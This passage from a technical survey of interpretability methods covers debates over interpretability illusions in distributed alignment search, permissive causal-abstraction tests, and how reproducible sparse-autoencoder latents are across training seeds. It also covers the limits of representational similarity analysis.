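Testing on new inputs did not expose the problem. The test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences, and the MLP direction still worked. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. An MLP with random weights can't have learned to track the order of names, so that direction was an artifact that passed the test.

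### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and others, who had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), they showed that removing the disconnected part also weakens directions that everyone considers correct. They applied this test to $h_3$ itself in the three-unit network. The next table adds the result for $v$, and for each direction when what remains of it is rescaled to length 1.

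| Direction | Output after patching | Disconnected part removed | Removed, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| $v$ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the test penalizes the correct direction more than the misleading one. Rescaling lets both directions keep their full effect. Wu and colleagues mistakenly expected rescaling to make $h_3$ look even worse, but their main point still holds because neither version of the test identifies $v$ as the problem.

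Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in the small network are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating the hidden layer can make $v$ the unit that ordinarily carries the signal and $h_3$ a combination of other units. Their argument about GPT-2 depends on treating the MLP as a meaningful unit, separate from the residual stream that bypasses it. This seems reasonable, since different components often have different functions.

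Wu and colleagues also objected that the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of sentences, which they would count as a failure. They pointed out that a 50% reduction in the log odds could mean a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 typically favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1, so a 47% reduction would lower those odds to roughly 6 to 1. A component that consistently had this effect would matter, particularly if several others did too.

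Their criticism of another experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested it on that same pair. Such a direction may do nothing more than produce that one answer. This objection doesn't apply to the name task, which used new sentences for testing.

Both sides agree that DAS can find useful directions and that a change in the output isn't enough to validate one. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, was also a co-author of the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

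### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general way to see what happened in the MLP. Let $w$ be the gradient of the output and $\Delta$ the difference between two activations. Patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the output by approximately $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. For a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to the effect of patching everything:

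$$\sum_i (w \cdot d_i)(d_i \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta.$$

A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together change the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, patching along $v$ adds 4 to the output, patching along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ subtracts 4, and patching $h_3$ adds 4. The first two effects normally cancel, but patching along $v$ alone produces the first without the second.

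Patching the DAS direction in GPT-2's MLP has an effect of 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP has an effect of −8%. If the effects approximately add, the rest of the MLP must contribute about −55 percentage points. Even the direction in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues present as a success, had an effect 17 points larger than that of the whole residual stream.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this excess is common and comes mostly from the training objective. DAS usually trains a direction to make the desired answer as likely as possible, which favours directions that overshoot. In six small models tested on film reviews, the learned direction in the final activation changed the output 2.0 to 4.8 times as much as replacing the entire input did. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input instead, most of the excess disappeared. The result held across fourteen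 models.

Inside the network, copying the activation only along an ordinary DAS direction had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at most places tested, including some where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. A larger effect is therefore not, by itself, stronger evidence that a direction represents the feature. Comparing a direction with the whole activation requires no extra training, and it would have raised doubts about the MLP direction immediately.

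### Too many explanations pass

Researchers can also run causal tests to check whether a network implements a whole algorithm. They use an alignment map to translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, swap a variable between two runs, apply the map in reverse to get an activation, and check the output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory of comparing networks with algorithms in this way.

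The proof by Sutter and colleagues that any network can match any algorithm assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations. Roughly, an unrestricted map can then identify the input from its activation and compute the value of each of the algorithm's variables. After a swap, it can convert the new values into an activation that produces the required answer, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

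Besides matching random networks, flexible maps gave a perfect score to the smallest Pythia models on the name task, which those models can't do. They also removed differences between layers that earlier work with linear maps had found. But as Pythia training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the map needed may therefore be better evidence than the score, especially when compared with a random network.

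Even with a simple map, more than one explanation may pass a test. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that many algorithms can match the same network. In small networks, several incompatible explanations can meet the same causal criteria.

A network that checks whether exactly one of two inputs is on shows how this can happen. Let $a$ and $b$ be 0 or 1, and let

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a),$$

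with the answer "yes" if $p + q$ is above 0.5. One explanation is that $p$ detects "$a$ without $b$", $q$ detects "$b$ without $a$", and the network answers "yes" if either is on. Another is that the sum $p + q$ is a single feature that already contains the answer, and the output copies it.

Both explanations pass every interchange test on all sixteen input pairs. If we copy $p$ from another run, the network outputs "yes" whenever the new $p$ or the old $q$ is on. If we copy the component along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which carries the sum, the network outputs the other run's answer. But "$a$ without $b$" is one of the network's features under only one of the explanations. Testing more input pairs can't settle whether it is one, because there are only sixteen.

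### Making the tests harder to pass

Researchers who defend causal tests reply that these problems come from permissive versions of the tests. They restrict the map, use held-out inputs and predict side effects as well as the main effect. Each change removes some artifacts.

Requiring the map to be linear rules out the result of Sutter and colleagues, but not the misleading MLP direction, which was linear and had only one dimension. Restricting where to search helps more with that problem. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, because earlier components can't send information around it at the token being patched. Testing on held-out inputs exposes a direction that fits only one pair of facts, but the MLP direction passed that test.

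Confirming a feature's predicted side effects probably adds the most evidence that it is real. If the direction in GPT-2's residual stream really carries name order, the components known to compute that order should write to the direction, and the components that use the order should read from it. Makelov and colleagues found both. The direction's cosine similarity with the direction to which the name-copying heads were most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.04 for random directions.

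Makelov and colleagues found that a popular method of editing a fact in a model's weights is nearly equivalent, in a range of middle layers, to patching along one direction with a large disconnected part. This helps explain why the edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. The paper also cites work from 2023 in which such edits often lacked the expected side effect of changing logically related facts. If an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still gives France as its country, the edit probably changed one answer rather than the model's knowledge of where the tower is.

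Even a demanding test needs a null model, because dictionaries with random parts also did well on causal editing. Applying the significance test from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* to DAS would mean training a new direction in each randomised network. The MLP with random weights is only one example of this, and it doesn't show how often named pairs of latents would pass.

Marks and colleagues ran one of the more demanding tests of labels and side effects together. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then read the labels of the latents in the classifier's circuit and chose those irrelevant to profession, which the researchers ablated. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.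 Ablating these latents would be unlikely to produce both changes if their labels were badly wrong. But the person chose many latents at once, so some labels could still be wrong.

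## Whether relations survive retraining

An SAE starts from random initial weights, which depend on the seed. If a researcher trains two SAEs on the same activations with different seeds, any difference between their dictionaries comes from the extraction rather than the network. A relation that holds in only one dictionary is therefore poor evidence about the network. To check a relation in the second dictionary, the researcher first has to find the same latents there.

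### How many latents come back

A dictionary's latents have no fixed order, so researchers comparing two dictionaries first have to pair up their latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

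By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. If latents recurred independently, both members of a given pair would recur only 9% of the time in the Llama SAEs.

Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a match. With nine seeds for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had sensible labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1, although its partner in the other run pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Shared latents had better labels on average, but a good label did not guarantee that a latent would recur.

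Other SAEs gave much higher figures. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found a close match for 94% of latents when they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, averaged the cosines instead of counting matches. For two dictionaries with $n$ latents each, their score is

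$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\big|\cos(a_i, a'_j)\big|,$$

where $M$ is a one-to-one pairing and $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are decoder directions. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached about 0.80.

| Study | Network | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 30% of latents |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | The same | 42% of latents |
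| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | Decoder cosine above 0.7 | 94% of latents |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | Average decoder cosine | 0.80 |

These results conflict less than they seem to. An average cosine similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of latents recur. Song and colleagues also ignored the encoder, used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose did on Pythia, and chose the training settings that gave the highest score. Similarity varied widely with how often latents were active, from a mean cosine of 0.96 for pairs of the most frequently active latents to 0.51 for pairs of the rarest.

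Paulo and Belrose found that ordinary SAEs, trained with a sparsity penalty, were more reproducible than TopK SAEs, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. The ordinary SAEs in Song and colleagues' experiments had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average reproducibility, but nobody has tested whether this explains the disagreement.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. If every activation is a sum of exactly $k$ directions, and the SAE perfectly reconstructs a sufficiently varied set of activations, then only one dictionary is possible, apart from the order and scale of its latents. With 16 latents and three active at a time, the theorem's example set contains 940,800 activations, but in practice TopK SAEs recovered an artificial dictionary of that size almost perfectly from 50,000 activations. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, so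 the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

Latents can be right even when runs agree poorly. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 artificial features, it recovered the features with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. Each feature had several good candidates, and different runs learned different spare latents.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

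Two runs can also agree because they have the same number of latents. Leask and colleagues tested the effect of changing that number by taking latents from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 and adding them one at a time to a dictionary of 768. Latents without a close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, such as one that fired on "make sure", tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information. Latents with a close counterpart tended to make reconstruction worse, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice.

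As well as being more complete, the larger dictionaries contained latents that could be broken into simpler parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents, to test whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. With about four parts per latent, the second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

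Dictionary size affects relations as well as latents. In a small dictionary, the "scientist" and "German" latents might both fire on Einstein's name, so a researcher would see them co-activate. In a large one, a single "Einstein" latent may fire instead, and its connection with the other two would appear only in the angles between their directions. A researcher who looked only for co-activation would conclude that the relation had vanished, although the network was the same. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

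### Ninety-six runs on one layer

With only two runs, a latent either recurs or it doesn't. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues, estimates how often each latent recurs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. The data came in the same order every time, so only the starting weights differed. For latent $i$ in one dictionary, the estimated reappearance probability is

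$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other dictionaries with a latent of cosine at least } 0.7}{95}.$$

A latent counts as stable here if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs (91 of 95), and unstable if it reappears in at most 5% (four runs). The average probability of reappearing was about 0.75, but relatively few latents were near that average. Roughly half were stable and 8–10% were unstable.

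A relation among several latents is less likely to survive retraining than the average reappearance rate of individual latents suggests. If seven weekday latents each reappeared with a probability of 0.75, independently of one another, all seven would reappear together in only 13% of runs. With a probability of 0.99 each, the figure would be 93%. Evaluating a claim about a ring of weekdays therefore requires the reappearance probability of each latent in the ring, since the average across the dictionary is not much help.

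Gerasimov and colleagues then compared what the two kinds of latent contribute by removing random sets of stable latents and sets of unstable latents four times as large. Unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, but the larger sets more than compensated for this. Removing the unstable latents still did far less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

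This makes sense if the loss hardly depends on the directions of these latents, since different runs can then learn different directions. But both measures are averages over ordinary text, so they could miss a latent that matters a lot in some rare situation.

The labels of stable and unstable latents also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable labels and 32% of the stable ones. GPT-5 distinguished stable latents from unstable ones from the labels alone with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100.

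Longer training reduced the number of unstable latents, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The proportion varied between models and layers, from 0.5% in one layer of Gemma 2 2B to 47% in the largest dictionary for one layer of Pythia-160M.

Gerasimov and colleagues also included a null model, which most relational tests lack. They repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the proportion of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of cosine thresholds. Recurrence therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, although labels for the random network's latents could still score well.

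The reason for the collapse is less certain. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, three times the number of latents in the SAE. If an SAE trained on the random network mostly assigns each latent to a single token, two runs might cover different tokens. Training an SAE with more latents than tokens would test this explanation.

### Stable groups with unstable members

Latents that change between training runs can still belong to a group that recurs. Suppose activations are spread evenly over a plane, and an SAE represents the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. An SAE trained with another seed uses directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can express any point in the plane as a sum of at most two of its directions with positive weights, and by symmetry both have the same loss.

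The closest match between the two sets has a cosine of 0.5, so all six latents fail the recurrence test. Yet both sets lie in the same plane, and within each set every pair of directions has a cosine of −0.5. Similarly, the phases of single grid cells in the rat's brain shifted while the differences between them stayed the same. But the constant angles between the SAE's latents are not evidence for three features. An SAE with three latents might spread them evenly over any plane like this one, so only the plane is a property of the network.

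Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data. They made 80 features that pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. The latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, but the subspace they covered was much more similar between runs than expected by chance.

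In GPT-2, they found that the directions of unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of stable ones. The main dimensions found in one run also described the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those runs' own dimensions did. Bhalla and colleagues' account of tiling, in which different dictionaries divide the same curve differently, predicts a similar result.

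The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than that from the artificial example because the subspace is so large. By the measure Gerasimov and colleagues use, the unstable latents cover the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions. Any direction has about 65% of its squared length in a random 500-dimensional subspace, so a good deal of overlap between runs is guaranteed. Activations also vary more along some directions than others, which would push both runs towards the same dimensions. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable latents by their directions gives better evidence. It did about as well on another run, so these latents seem to occupy a particular region.

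Claims about a group of latents can be reasonable even when claims about its individual members are not. If a relation connects two subspaces, such as one for places and one for dates, a researcher can check it in a new dictionary without finding the old latents. A claim that latent 4,012 excites latent 977 may have no counterpart in the new dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead built a dictionary from latents that recur. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. It scored slightly better on interpretability and on probing with one latent, but slightly worse on two tests of causal editing.

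### Crowded latents recur more often

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability within a single dictionary. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and tried to predict which latents would recur in both of the other runs and which in neither. The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's direction and its ten closest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency and 87% for six measures combined.

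The match between dictionaries was closest in the most crowded regions. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that every run would have to find an isolated direction, whereas runs could learn different directions in a crowded region. The matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest candidates. This is evidence against another explanation they considered, that crowded latents pass merely because some direction in the other dictionary is always close by.

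This is unusually direct evidence that a relation between latents is informative about each of them, since the crowding is measured in one run and the recurrence in others. But it is only evidence about reproducibility. Absorption also crowds latents, as with "starts with S" and "short" in dictionary B, and would probably recur with a new seed.

Trained on Pythia-70M, the predictor worked almost as well on larger Pythia models as one trained on them directly. But on GPT-2 it did worse than chance until Lim and colleagues rescaled the measures for that model, which raised its score from 41% to 77%. As in the 96-run study, every SAE was trained on the data in the same order, which probably makes latents easier to match.

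### Whether the effects recur

Two latents can point in the same direction and still fire on different inputs. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when each is removed. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds for each of three settings, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, another image model. For each pair of matched latents, Li ablated one, then separately ablated the other, and measured the two changes in the model's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$. The pair passes if

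$$\frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25,$$

summed over 500 images that the SAEs had not seen. The difference between the two effects can then be at most half the size of the first effect.

| Setting | Matched pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
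| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but between 11% and 41% of the pairs with cosines that high failed. The usual standard for calling two latents the same is therefore too lenient for anyone who wants to ablate them. The low figure for layer 6 may be partly because its SAEs were hardly sparse, with 552 latents active at once.

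A formula in Li's paper helps to explain the failures. At the layer where the ablation happens, the same error can be written as

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how well the two latents' activity agrees across the images, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the most favourable $r$, the error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so it can't fall to 0.25 unless $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two latents with a cosine of 0.7 would miss this mark even if they fired in perfect agreement.

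Li used a separate group of SAEs to set stricter thresholds, 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. These thresholds mispredicted the result for at most 3.4% of pairs. A rule that compared what the latents add at the edited layer mispredicted at most 1.3%, but Li devised it after seeing the first results. In one case that held up on new images, two latents added nearly the same thing at the edited layer but changed the output differently.

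The controls almost never passed. In each setting, none of 3,200 pairs passed when the second SAE's decoder directions were random and frozen. When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed. A pass is therefore strong evidence that two latents are counterparts, but much weaker evidence that either is a real feature, because these controls contain nothing like absorption.

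Li also tried to replace a latent with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other dictionary. This fixed at most 11 poor matches in any setting, out of 544 to 2,048, though it might have fixed many if unstable latents were just different ways of describing a shared subspace. One likely reason for the low number is that a latent's activity has a cutoff at zero, so a fixed sum of other latents can span the right directions and still be active on the wrong inputs. The subspaces may therefore recur without giving researchers a way to transfer an intervention from one dictionary to another.

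### Comparing different networks

A harder test is to retrain the network or use a different one. The two networks' neurons don't correspond, so researchers often compare relations between inputs instead. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), they give both networks the same images and measure the distance between the activations for every pair of images in each network. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists of distances. If both networks have similar activations for a dog and a cat but very different ones for a plane, the score will be high, even if their individual neurons differ. Neuroscientists use the same method to compare networks with brains.

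Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, showed that two networks can get a high score while using entirely different features. Suppose one network responds to an animal's or vehicle's shape, and the other only to the position of a single coloured pixel that someone has added to each picture. Here are some made-up distances:

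| Pair | Shape network | Pixel network, pixels at 0 (dog), 1 (cat) and 4 (plane) | Pixel network, pixels at 0 (dog), 4 (cat) and 1 (plane) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Dog and plane | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Cat and plane | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Correlation with the shape network | | 0.94 | −0.76 |

The two networks look nearly identical with the first arrangement of pixels and like opposites with the second, although the pixel network uses the same feature both times.

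Dujmović and colleagues trained one network on ordinary photographs in ten categories and another on copies in which the position of one pixel indicated the category. The second network classified the altered photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance without the pixel. When the distances between pixel positions followed the distances between the categories' representations in the first network, the two networks' representational similarity analysis (RSA) score on altered photographs was about as high as the score for two normally trained networks. The score was much lower with other pixel arrangements.

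They repeated the experiment with recordings from macaque visual cortex. A network that relied entirely on a small added patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on natural images did.

The researchers placed these pixels and patches deliberately, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary photographs have the same effect. But the researchers argue that it could be common. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from planes in all three. A network that relied on texture and one that relied on shape could therefore produce similar distances. Images that separate these properties, such as a cat's outline filled with a metal texture, would help distinguish the two networks.

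*Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) makes a related philosophical objection. Different similarity measures identify different mechanisms as the shared one, and the method doesn't determine which is relevant to recognising objects. Even the finding that networks are growing more alike depends on the measure. Lim and colleagues cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that most of the apparent convergence in overall distances disappeared after calibration, though the same inputs still tended to be close neighbours across networks.

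### Reality or a shared bias

Two runs that differ only in seed share the training text, the network, the type of SAE and the number of latents. Any of these could produce the same artifact in both runs, as the sparsity penalty would with dictionary B.

Constraints can make a dictionary more reproducible without making it more accurate. In the GPT-2 experiments, ordinary SAEs with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. An SAE that always started from the same weights and saw the same data would be perfectly reproducible, but this would not be evidence that its features are real. In a similar case, Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, so the matches other researchers had found between its layers may be partly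 due to the shared seed. Li cites a 2026 study by Brzozowski and Chung that traces the stability of another type, archetypal SAEs, to how they are initialised and how their stability is scored.

Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency routinely, but they agree that it is no substitute for evidence that the network uses a feature. They also warn that emphasizing consistency could lead people to neglect rare features, which recur less often and may include features for minority groups and less common languages.

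A better test would change more than the seed. If a relation between "French text" and latents for French words still holds when the corpus, dictionary size and SAE type all change, it is less likely to be an artifact of any one of those choices. Changing all of them at once will also break some relations between real features, as it did for Einstein, so a failure is harder to interpret than a pass.

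Nobody has measured how often known artifacts recur when SAEs are retrained, although artificial data would make this fairly easy. Chanin and colleagues built a case with four features in which the SAE reliably absorbed one into another. Someone could train 96 SAEs on that data and count how often the absorbed latent reappears. If it reappeared nearly every time, a high reappearance probability would barely help distinguish absorbed latents from correct ones.
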